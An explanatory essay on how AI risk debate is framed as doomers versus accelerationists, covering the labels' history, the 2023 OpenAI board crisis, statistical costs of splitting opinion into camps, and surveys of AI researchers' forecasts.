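# Doomers and accelerationists: how the two-camp picture of AI risk debates affects forecasts, research and policy

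## The two labels and what they claim about opinion

A "doomer" is someone who thinks advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may well cause a catastrophe, and an "accelerationist" is someone who wants companies to build AI as fast as they can. People often use "doomer" as an insult, while accelerationists mostly chose their own name. Journalists, investors and politicians regularly describe opinion on AI risk as a contest between these two groups. That description implies some claims about what people believe, which researchers can check with surveys.

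An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work, though the term has no settled definition. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI, sets the threshold at systems that compete with the best humans at almost any task. That is a much higher standard than matching an ordinary office worker.

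The third term, p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. It began as shorthand on LessWrong, an online forum for people interested in rationality and AI, and reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. People often give the number without a date or a definition of doom. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic, put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%, according to a February 2024 Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*. He added that otherwise things would go "really, really great". His view is hard to place in a scheme that treats people as either frightened or enthusiastic.

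### How the labels spread

Both words are older than the debate over AI. In the 2010s, "doomer" described an online subculture of people who despaired over peak oil, overpopulation and the collapse of society. Accelerationism goes back to the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who speculated in the 1970s that pushing certain forces within capitalism further might transform society.

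The AI version of accelerationism dates from May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to do the most good and that includes many people worried about AI catastrophe. Some of the first readers liked the idea, and several asked what it was, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis.

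*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by beff, starts from thermodynamics. On this account, matter tends to arrange itself into forms that capture free energy and dissipate it. Life is one such form, evolution refines it, and intelligence speeds it up. Capitalism continues the process, because competition directs resources to the firms and states that use them best. Beff argues that regulators have only crude models of this chaotic system, and that when they suppress variety they remove what allows it to adapt. Beff concludes that people should help the process along and let markets find uses for each new technology, and is untroubled by the prospect of intelligence moving out of biological bodies altogether.

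A reader replied with the story of a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the universe would prefer to recycle her nutrients. This is a good objection, because even if the physics were right, a tendency in nature doesn't give anyone a duty to assist it. The notes also list replies to "AGI alarmists", so the movement had identified its opponents from the start, well before most of the public had heard of either side.

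The alarm became public in the spring of 2023. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 50,000 people, including Elon Musk, soon signed it. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the heads of the companies doing most to commercialise AI did not sign. In the same weeks Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a powerful enough AI would kill everyone, wrote in *TIME* that stopping the danger might require an airstrike on a rogue data centre.

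The letter's signatories did not all hold the same position. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote it with advice from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories first saw it when asked to sign. The institute acknowledged that not all of them fully agreed with the letter. It denied wanting a ban on AI research, and said it also took bias, misinformation and damage to workers seriously.

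Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a shorter text, a single sentence dated May 30 that ranked reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, but no leader of Meta did. The doomer camp's most famous declaration was therefore signed by people who ran the leading laboratories building the technology.

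*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) replied from the other side on October 16 and became the best-known statement of accelerationism. It also gave accelerationism a wealthy sponsor, since Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He argues that AI can prevent deaths, for instance from disease and car crashes, so slowing it leads to more deaths, and that letting these preventable deaths happen is "a form of murder". He assumes, without arguing for it, that faster AI would not cause comparable deaths of its own, which doomers dispute. He includes "existential risk" in a list of names for a campaign of demoralisation, alongside "sustainability" and "tech ethics", and describes people who hold such ideas as captured by them. He names Beff Jezos among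 his "patron saints".

### The OpenAI board crisis

A month later, the press used the labels to explain a dispute at OpenAI. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Altman as chief executive and said little about why. The next day, Fortune (2023) reported a leading theory: strain over the company's nonprofit origins, which overlapped with an industry schism between "accelerationists" and "doomers". *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) recounts that by Sunday Andreessen was posting furiously about the doomer movement. Altman had his job back within days, but the explanation had caught on. The British magazine Prospect presented the affair as an apparent debate between two rival schools, with several doomers on the board.

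The fullest version came in The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*. It describes "doomers", who think AI poses an existential risk and so want stricter regulation, and "boomers", who play down that fear and stress progress. It says doomers tended to be well-funded early movers with proprietary models, while boomers were more often smaller firms that were trying to catch up and liked open-source software. It adds that stricter rules might benefit the leaders, and that none of the companies that had backed the extinction statement had paused its own work. The article also records cases that did not fit. Altman seemed to sympathise with both groups, and Microsoft worried about safety, though less. Meta, despite its size, had become the champion of open-source start-ups, and Apple was hardly talking about AI.

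The two-camp story now looks like a poor explanation of why the board fired Altman. OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They found that the decision resulted from a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, and that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. Their finding is slightly less reliable because they were working for a committee of the board that took over after the crisis.

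Witnesses with no reason to protect Altman have since said much the same under oath. In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the former board member Helen Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) also reports that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped to remove Altman, confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, complained that he told different people opposite things, though she had wanted him to stay. Altman told the court that he was honest.

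Safety was still relevant. Sutskever had warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and a board meant to keep a dangerous technology in responsible hands has a safety reason to object when its chief executive withholds information. Most likely, people who worried about AI removed a man they had stopped trusting. The two schools of thought explain who some of those people were, but little about the timing or grounds of the removal.

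### The labels in 2026

The framing was still in use in September 2026, when the news agency AFP published a guide to who is who, which eNCA ran as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). AFP wrote that the debate "has hardened into warring camps -- and a cautious middle". Its doomers include Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. Its accelerationists include Andreessen; David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar"; Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator; and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips. AFP places OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in the middle.

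The two-camp picture has some basis, because the two sides do oppose each other on at least some issues. Andreessen and his allies fund political action committees that back pro-AI legislators, and Anthropic is leading an effort to match them.

AFP's placement of people in the camps is odder. Amodei is put with the doomers, though he heads a company that AFP itself describes as a giant "pushing out cutting-edge technology". Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is put with the accelerationists because he thinks their warnings of existential danger are overblown, but someone can think that without wanting AI development to speed up. The middle camp consists of corporations, and AFP reports how they position themselves in Washington, which is little evidence of how many people hold a moderate view.

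NPR, the American public radio network, reported in the same month that the debate is not a clash of two sides. Others had been saying so since the labels became popular. In March 2023 Semafor sorted criticisms of AI into five kinds: killer robots, lost jobs, bias, privacy and national security. That September, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described three factions. Some were concerned with the far future and others with the harm chatbots and deepfakes were already doing. This division follows the older split between AI safety and AI ethics.

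"Doomer" refers to a belief about what AI might do, and "accelerationist" to a preference about how fast to build it, so the two are not opposites. Both labels fit someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five but still wants their own country or company to race ahead, for fear of who would get there otherwise. Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy but wants to slow down to protect jobs fits neither.

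### Four claims

The statement that opinion on AI risk divides into doomers and accelerationists combines several claims, and some can be true even if others are false.

1. Opinion has two peaks. Ask a large number of people how dangerous AI is, plot the answers, and they will bunch near each end with a dip between. Statisticians call such a distribution bimodal.
2. One scale, running from fear to enthusiasm, captures opinion. Once we know where a person stands on it, their views on how soon AGI will come, or which harms matter, add little.
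3. Most people belong to one camp or the other, and those in between are few.
4. Knowing a person's camp tells you which policies that person supports.

Claims 1 and 3 sound alike but are different. Suppose that a tenth of the population sits at each extreme and the rest is spread evenly between them. A plot of their opinions would have two peaks, yet four people in five would belong to no camp. Reporters tend to draw on the extremes, so they could describe both peaks accurately and still mislead readers about everyone else.

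The existence of three positions is enough to argue against claim 2, without a survey. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, an online essay, distinguishes doomers, boosters and "realists", who care about the harms AI does now. Doomers and realists agree, against boosters, that AI poses serious risks. Realists and boosters agree, against doomers, that extinction should not be a big worry at present. Doomers and boosters agree, against realists, that progress is extremely fast and something like AGI may be only a few years off. These three positions cannot all fit on one line if each question divides it at a single point, with those on one side answering yes and those on the other no. On such a line the two ends can never agree with each other against the middle, but whichever group we put in the middle, the other two agree against it on one of these questions.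 Axios also noticed that both sides of the doom-or-boom debate take AI to be immensely powerful. How much this matters depends on how many people hold the realist position, and the essay gives no count.

Claim 4 matters most to policymakers, and The Economist had it in mind when it tied each group to a view of regulation and open-source software. Counterexamples are easy to find. Bengio and Altman both signed the one-sentence statement about extinction, but Bengio had helped draft the call for a pause and Altman had not signed it. But the claim is about what is usual, so a few famous exceptions don't refute it. It could hold even where the other claims fail, because a legislator has to vote yes or no on a bill, however varied the opinions behind the vote, and may well look to the nearest camp for advice.

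## What is lost when opinions are sorted into two groups, and how to test for camps

People differ by degrees in how dangerous they think AI is and how fast they want it to develop. Labelling them doomers or accelerationists divides these ranges of opinion into two groups. Statisticians call this dichotomising, and they have measured how much information it loses. Dividing people this way always produces two groups, whatever the data look like, so being able to sort people into camps is not evidence that the camps exist. Testing for camps takes other methods.

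### The cost of cutting a scale in two

Suppose four people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 9%, 11% and 60%, and we call everyone above 10% a doomer. The people at 9% and 11% nearly agree but are now in opposite camps, and the person at 11% shares a camp with the one at 60%. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, make the same point with four people placed along a bell curve, then calculate the damage done by splitting people into two groups.

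Researchers measure this loss with correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two things move together. Its square is the share of the variation in one thing that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. If opinions follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) and we split people into two equal halves at the median, the correlation between that opinion and anything else shrinks to 0.798 times its original size. This is because people in the upper half of a bell curve are, on average, 0.798 standard deviations above the middle, and after the split that average is all we know about where any of them stands.

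The label keeps about 64% of the explained variation, because 0.798 squared is 0.637. If people's views on the danger of AI correlate at 0.40 with their support for a new law, the full scale accounts for 16% of the variation in support and the label for only 10%. For a researcher testing whether the two are related, using the label is like throwing away 36% of the respondents.

Splitting can distort results even more in small samples. MacCallum and colleagues drew 50 simulated people from a population in which two variables correlated at 0.40. In the sample, the correlation was 0.30 and statistically significant. When they split one variable at the median, it fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant. When they split both, 13 people were high on both variables, 13 were low on both, and 12 fell into each of the two mixed groups, which left a correlation of 0.06.

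Most people who use the word "doomer" mean a smaller group than the more worried half of the population, and splitting opinions away from the middle loses more information. If the label covers only people at least one standard deviation above the average, about one person in six, the multiplier drops from 0.80 to 0.66 and the label keeps 44% of the explained variation. These figures assume bell curves. MacCallum and colleagues think that only extreme departures from that shape would change the figures much, but p(doom) may be such a case if most people answer with a few per cent and a small minority answer with more than half.

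Splitting two variables at once can also create effects that aren't there. In another simulation, two variables correlated at 0.50, but only one affected the outcome. After median splits on both, the other also showed a statistically significant effect. This happens because people on the same side of a split still differ on the first variable, and the second partly predicts those differences. Suppose, for instance, that support for a pause depends only on how dangerous people think AI is, and that people who see more danger also expect AGI sooner. A researcher who sorted everyone into high and low on both questions could easily conclude that expecting AGI soon makes people want a pause.

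Psychologists, like journalists, sometimes split a graded variable into two groups. MacCallum and colleagues found that 110 of 958 articles in three psychology journals between 1998 and 2000 did this, and only 22 of the 110 gave a reason. Surveys that offer a fixed set of answers also group opinions, though more finely. Simulations in *smartcor* (2026) show that ordinary correlations between two five-category answers are moderately too low, and that the error grows as the number of categories falls. Polychoric correlation largely corrects for this if the underlying opinions follow a bell curve.

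### Two opinions make four combinations

As the previous section noted, some people do not belong clearly to either camp. We can estimate how many with a simple model. Suppose we ask a population how dangerous AI is and how fast its development should go, the answers to each question follow a bell curve, and we split each curve at its median. People who see more danger than the median and want slower development fit the word "doomer", and people who see less danger and want faster development fit "accelerationist". The rest fall into two mixed groups, those who see more danger but want faster development and those who see less danger but want slower development.

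The size of each group depends on the correlation, ρ, between seeing danger and wanting to go slow. If the two views follow a bivariate normal distribution, the share of people below both medians is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), a result that Meyer's *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) traces to Stieltjes in 1889. The share above both medians is the same, so the two labels together cover 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π of the population. The other two combinations each have a share of arccos(ρ)/(2π), according to MathWorld's *Bivariate Normal Distribution*.

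We can also get the answer by drawing the population as a round cloud of dots with two straight lines through its centre. One line separates people who see more danger than the median from those who see less, and the other separates people who want to go slower from those who want to go faster. If the opinions are unrelated, the lines cross at right angles and make four equal quarters. As the correlation ρ rises, the angle between the lines narrows, and its cosine is always ρ. Because the cloud is round, each wedge's share of the people equals its share of the full circle. At ρ = 0.5 the angle is 60 degrees, so the two wedges without a label take up 120 of the 360 degrees and contain a third of the people.

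| Correlation between seeing danger and wanting to go slow | Angle between the lines | Fit a label | Fit neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 78° | 56% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 67% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 80% | 20% |

Even at a correlation of 0.8, which would be very strong for two different survey questions, a fifth of the population fits neither label. Splitting at the median also makes the labels fit as many people as possible, because it counts those who lean very slightly one way. If we reserve the labels for people at least one standard deviation from the average on both questions, the two camps together contain only about one person in eight at a correlation of 0.5.

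The cloud in this model has one centre and thins out evenly from there. We built it without camps, yet two thirds of its members fit the label "doomer" or "accelerationist". A commentator who sorted this population might think the result confirmed the two-camp picture.

Listening mainly to people at the extremes can strengthen that impression. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) describe how studying only the two ends of a scale affects results, including how strong a relationship appears. In the model above, keeping only the most and least worried sixths of the population raises the correlation between the two opinions from 0.5 to about 0.68, and the share of people who fit a label from 67% to 80%.

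### Why correlated opinions do not prove camps

Sociologists faced this problem in the 1990s, when American commentators were sure that the public had split into two hostile cultures. *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson, 1996) separated four things that people meant by polarization. Opinion can be widely dispersed, and it can be bimodal, with views clustered around two positions. It can show constraint, meaning that a person's view on one issue predicts their view on others. It can also be consolidated, meaning that opinions line up with an identity such as religion or, in the AI debate, an employer.

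DiMaggio and colleagues imagined a society in which everyone holds an extreme view on every question but picks which extreme by flipping a coin each time. The public is as divided as possible on each question, but there are no camps, because two people who disagree on one question have an even chance of agreeing on the next. DiMaggio and colleagues expected such a society to suffer gridlock rather than civil strife. They concluded that constraint, the tendency for opinions on different questions to go together, is necessary but not sufficient for the kind of polarisation that matters politically.

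The cloud of dots is the opposite case, since its opinions correlate but do not cluster. Real populations can also show one property without the other, so we need to check both. Baldassarri and Gelman (2007), in *Partisans without constraint*, noted that Americans' answers on individual issues had become no more spread out over two or three decades, even as the electorate became more partisan. They therefore proposed treating rising correlations between issues as a form of polarisation, which is reasonable for studying political parties. For AI, a correlation between views on danger and views on speed supports the claim that one scale running from fear to enthusiasm captures much of opinion, but it doesn't show whether people cluster at the ends of that scale.

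### The shape of the distribution

The most direct way to check whether answers cluster is to plot them. The political scientist Fiorina (2024) contrasts a bell curve, where most people are near the centre, with a polarised distribution, where most are near the extremes. Many published surveys give only an average and a standard deviation, which are not enough to tell these distributions apart.

Suppose half of the respondents choose 1 on a five-point scale and half choose 5. The standard deviation is 2.0, the largest possible. If the respondents spread evenly over all five points, it is 1.41. If half choose 2 and half choose 4, it is only 1.0, so a reader who went by the standard deviation would think the even spread more polarised than the split between 2 and 4. Responses with a single peak in the middle can also have a standard deviation of 1.0.

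DiMaggio and colleagues used kurtosis to detect bimodality. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of each person's distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. A bell curve scores 0, flatter distributions score below 0, and an even split between two points scores −2. Kurtosis reflects whether the middle is empty but not how far apart the two sides are.

In the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray's approach to measuring polarization, antagonism grows with the distance between people (alienation) and with the number who share one's own position (identification). In one simple version, we take each ordered pair of positions, square the share of people at the first, multiply by the share at the second and by the distance between them, and add up the results. *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (2025) re-examines the axioms behind this approach.

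| Answers on a scale from 1 to 5 | Standard deviation | Kurtosis | Esteban–Ray measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 1, half at 5 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 1.00 |
| A fifth at each point | 1.41 | −1.3 | 0.32 |
| Half at 2, half at 4 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.50 |
| 6%, 25%, 38%, 25%, 6% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.26 |

Only the Esteban–Ray measure ranks both clean splits above both of the other patterns and also gives the wider split, between 1 and 5, a higher score than the narrower one. Many other measures exist. In *Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2016) distinguish nine senses of polarisation, each with its own formula, and point out that measures of spread and dispersion ignore groups.

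No single statistic can replace looking at the histogram. Kurtosis, for example, can fail to detect two camps when one is much smaller than the other. If 15% of people give one answer and 85% give another, excess kurtosis is about +1.8, and a positive value normally indicates consensus. The histogram can also mislead, because a single peak may hide two overlapping groups. When two groups of equal size each follow a bell curve of the same width, two peaks appear only if the group averages are more than two within-group standard deviations apart.

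For questions about probability, such as p(doom), the number of peaks can also depend on the scale. Suppose that opinions follow a single bell curve in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1% is as far from 1% as 9% is from 50%. If the curve centres on even odds and about one person in six answers above 85%, plotting the same answers as percentages produces low humps near 7% and 93%, because the percentage scale squeezes the extremes together. A finding of two peaks in p(doom) would be more convincing if the peaks appeared on both scales.

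### Latent class analysis

Peaks on one question are still a crude guide to camps, since a camp is a group of people who agree on many things. Latent class analysis uses a person's whole pattern of answers. The analyst assumes that the population consists of some number of hidden groups, or classes, and that each class has its own typical answers. The central assumption is that membership explains every link between the questions. Among members of one class, knowing how someone answered about danger gives no further help in guessing how they answered about speed. The probability of any set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on is then

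P(a₁, a₂, a₃, …) = Σₖ wₖ · P(a₁ | k) · P(a₂ | k) · P(a₃ | k) · …

where wₖ is the share of the population in class k. A computer searches for the class sizes and answer patterns that make the actual survey responses most probable. The analyst repeats this with one class, two, three and so on. Extra classes never fit worse, so analysts compare the models using a score that penalises each additional quantity they have to estimate. The two-camp picture predicts that two classes will win, one worried and cautious, the other confident and in a hurry.

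A median split, by contrast, sets the number of groups at two and puts half the people in each before anyone has looked at the data. MacCallum and colleagues argue that researchers who believe in distinct types should have to use methods of this sort to show that the types exist. Their example is a long dispute in personality psychology over whether people who monitor their own behaviour closely are a separate type. One pair of researchers found two classes, in a ratio of about 60 to 40, and another pair argued that the trait was a matter of degree. Even if the two classes were real, a median split would have put at least one person in ten in the wrong one.

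Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022), in *Whose AI?*, applied latent class analysis to a nationally representative survey of 2,700 American adults about the risks and benefits of AI. They found five classes:

- the negative, who saw more risk than benefit;
- the ambivalent, who saw high risks and high benefits;
- the tepid, who saw slightly more benefit than risk;
- the ambiguous, who saw moderate amounts of both;
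- the indifferent, who saw little of either.

The negative class resembles a mild version of the doomers, but it has no enthusiastic opposite, since the tepid are barely on the positive side. The ambivalent, ambiguous and indifferent classes fit the two-camp picture even less well. They differ mainly in how much they think AI matters, counting both benefits and harms, and a single scale from fear to enthusiasm would put all three near its midpoint. The survey predates ChatGPT and covered AI's risks and benefits broadly, so it is weak evidence about opinion on extinction or about the public today.

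The method can find classes in a population that has none. When opinions vary gradually, a few classes running from low to high can approximate the scale, and with enough respondents they will fit better than a single class. The method would split the smooth cloud in the earlier example this way if we asked its members several questions about each opinion. If the classes simply rank people from low to high on everything, the population probably varies by degree, and the analyst should check whether a model with a continuous scale fits just as well. Classes that cross, such as one high on both risk and benefit, show at least that one scale is not enough. Bao and colleagues' classes do cross, so their result is stronger evidence against a single scale than for exactly five kinds of people.

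### Splitting uncertainty from disagreement

All of these tests treat each person's answer as a fixed position. But someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% is mostly expressing uncertainty, and may have more in common with someone at 10% than you would expect from the gap. Variance decomposition separates each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people.

If an event either happens or doesn't, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is its probability, and this is greatest at 50%. Suppose we pick one respondent at random and adopt that person's belief. Our total uncertainty about the event is then the average of all respondents' p(1 − p), which measures individual uncertainty, plus the variance of p across respondents, which measures disagreement.

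If half of a population puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and the other half at 99%, the total variance is 0.25, and disagreement between the halves accounts for 96% of it. These are camps in the full sense, because each side is nearly certain. If half say 5% and half say 50%, a newspaper could fairly report a tenfold difference between the two sides, but disagreement accounts for only 25% of the total variance. The other 75% is individuals' own uncertainty, most of it among those at 50%, who think the catastrophe is as likely as not.

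Uncertainty about quantities such as economic growth can also be divided into disagreement between people and each person's own uncertainty, provided that people give a range and not just a best guess. In experts' forecasts of AI's effects on the economy, individual uncertainty is usually the larger part. This result reflects how firmly experts hold their positions, but it doesn't show whether those positions form clusters. If people's probabilities for an event were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with no clusters, disagreement would make up a third of the total, more than in the population where everyone answers either 5% or 50%.

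Researchers can extend the method with conditional forecasts, made on the assumption that something else happens, such as rapid AI progress. Suppose one forecaster expects growth of 6% in 2030 and another expects 2%. If both would say 6% given rapid progress and 2% without it, they disagree only about how fast AI will improve. They would probably converge once they saw how fast it was improving, but we should not expect the same of two people who disagree about what powerful AI would do.

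## What surveys of AI researchers show

Commentators who describe two camps often have AI researchers in mind, and three surveys of those researchers are detailed enough to test the description. It implies that opinion has two peaks, that a single scale from fear to enthusiasm captures it, that most people belong to a camp, and that a person's camp predicts which policies they support.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest of the three surveys. Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies where AI is heading. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI research venues, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in 2025.

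Luye Bao, who led the latent class analysis of the American public, also surveyed scientists for *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Bao contacted researchers at American institutions who had published papers related to AI between 2010 and 2020. Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a further analysis in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2025.

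The third survey is much smaller but the most relevant to the doomer and accelerationist labels. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, set out to find which beliefs explain experts' disagreement about existential risk, after noticing that people online had begun calling each other by these labels. Field mostly invited authors from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, along with PhD students and AI safety researchers.

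| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Response rate | What respondents judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao | March–April 2022 | 2,352 | 8% | How likely ten risks and benefits of AI are |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | The probability of five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad |
| Field | Mid-2024 or later | 111 | 10% | Whether they agree with nine statements about AI safety |

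The date for Field is inferred because some respondents read an extract from a June 2024 essay. In all three surveys, most of the people invited did not reply.

### Optimists who see a risk of extinction

Grace and colleagues asked all respondents to assume that unaided machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they call high-level machine intelligence. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The survey gave rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of an extremely good outcome and human extinction as an example of an extremely bad one.

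In this survey, 68% of respondents were net optimists, meaning they gave more probability to good outcomes than to bad ones. Yet 48% of the net optimists, or about a third of all respondents, also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Similarly, 59% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

Across the whole sample, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The worried optimists make up more than half of this group. If a commentator called everyone at or above 5% a doomer, most of the doomers would think AI is more likely to turn out well than badly.

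The published figures also imply that fewer than half of respondents belong to a confident camp, if "confident" means leaning one way and giving less than a 5% chance to the extreme outcome on the other side. Confident optimists are 52% of net optimists, or 35% of the sample. Everyone who isn't a net optimist makes up 32% of the sample, so net pessimists are at most 32% and confident pessimists at most 13% of the sample.

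AI Impacts summed up the survey by saying that there are "few confident optimists or pessimists about advanced AI". That is accurate about the pessimists, but it understates the number of optimists if a third of the field gives extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance. A sizeable group of researchers has little fear of extinction, as the two-camp picture implies, but no group of similar size is convinced that extinction is likely.

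The average answer for extremely bad outcomes was 9% and the median was 5%, as we would expect from many small answers and a few large ones. Since 58% of respondents answered at least 5% and 38% answered at least 10%, the average would have been above 9% if more than about 12% had answered 50% or higher. So no more than about one in eight respondents thought that extinction, or something as bad, was at least as likely as not. There could still be a small second peak at the top of the scale, but it would include far less than half the field.

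The respondents did not feel very far apart on timing, either. In the preprint of the same paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, while 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% said "not much".

### The dispute over wording

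Several researchers think the survey's questions produced the worry that its results show. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says many of them come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objects in particular to the instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, because not every AI researcher thinks it will.

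Dietterich is right that this instruction changes what the answers mean, because it makes them conditional forecasts. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance of extinction if they do, puts the overall risk from them at 5%. Newspapers that reported a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity left out the condition.

But telling respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist doesn't seem to have raised their estimates. Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent one of three questions, without that instruction, about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the human species. The share who answered 10% or more was 47% for the general version, 51% when the cause was human inability to control AI, and 41% when the question covered only the next hundred years. It was 38% for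 the question that Dietterich criticised.

In those figures, respondents gave slightly higher probabilities to extinction caused by a loss of control than to extinction from AI by any route, even though the first is included in the second and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered each version, and the gap is small enough that it could be chance, but the inconsistency suggests that we should not read much into the difference between 5% and 10%.

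Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because its questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. Some critics also distrusted the survey's funding, since AI Impacts has received money from donors linked to effective altruism. Grace replied that it is worth having at least one survey of whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern.

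AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, gives a fuller defence against the suspicion that worried people were keener to take part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid respondents so that people with no special interest would also reply. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit when they saw the word "extinction". Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%.

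This is a good answer to the charge that committed doomers inflated the results, but it gives us less reason to trust the numbers. Someone who can hardly remember thinking about a question and answers 5% may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this on members of the public in 2023. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, an online critique of the institute's later work, reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Grace and colleagues cite the same experiment as a reason for caution. They think AI researchers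 may be less easily swayed because of their quantitative training, and note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities.

Even within one survey, wording changed some answers substantially. The forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, it did not reach 50% until 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

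O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who ran their own survey from University College London, argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking experts to put a probability on extinction "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty". That would be a fair criticism of a survey that collected one p(doom) figure from each person. It is less fair to the question with five outcomes, which let respondents express both hope and fear, and 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

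The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, and so is any count of doomers based on a cut-off such as 5% or 10%. The finding that many researchers feel both hope and fear is more reliable, because Bao found the same combination without asking for percentages or mentioning extinction.

### Hope and fear on separate scales

Bao asked scientists to rate ten possible effects of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all likely" to "certain". The list included five benefits, such as strengthening the American economy or improving people's health, and five risks, such as worsening inequality, threatening personal liberties or displacing workers. Bao dropped one benefit and one risk that did not fit cleanly with the others, then grouped the scientists by their pattern of answers to the remaining eight.

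Bao found that the largest class, about 41% of the scientists, was ambivalent and rated both the benefits and the risks as likely. Of the other classes, one saw high benefits and low risks, and another saw high risks and rather low benefits. If opinion ran along a single scale from fear to enthusiasm, people who saw more benefit would see less risk, which fits those two classes but not the ambivalent one.

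The 2025 article puts the same share in the ambivalent class but divides up the rest differently, as O'Donovan and colleagues report.

| Class | What its members expected | Dissertation, 2022 | Journal article, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High benefits, high risks | 41% | 40.9% |
| Supportive or positive | High benefits, low risks | 23% | 20.6% |
| Sceptical | Low benefits, high risks | 21% | 9.5% |
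| Ambiguous | Middling benefits and risks | 9% | 28.8% |
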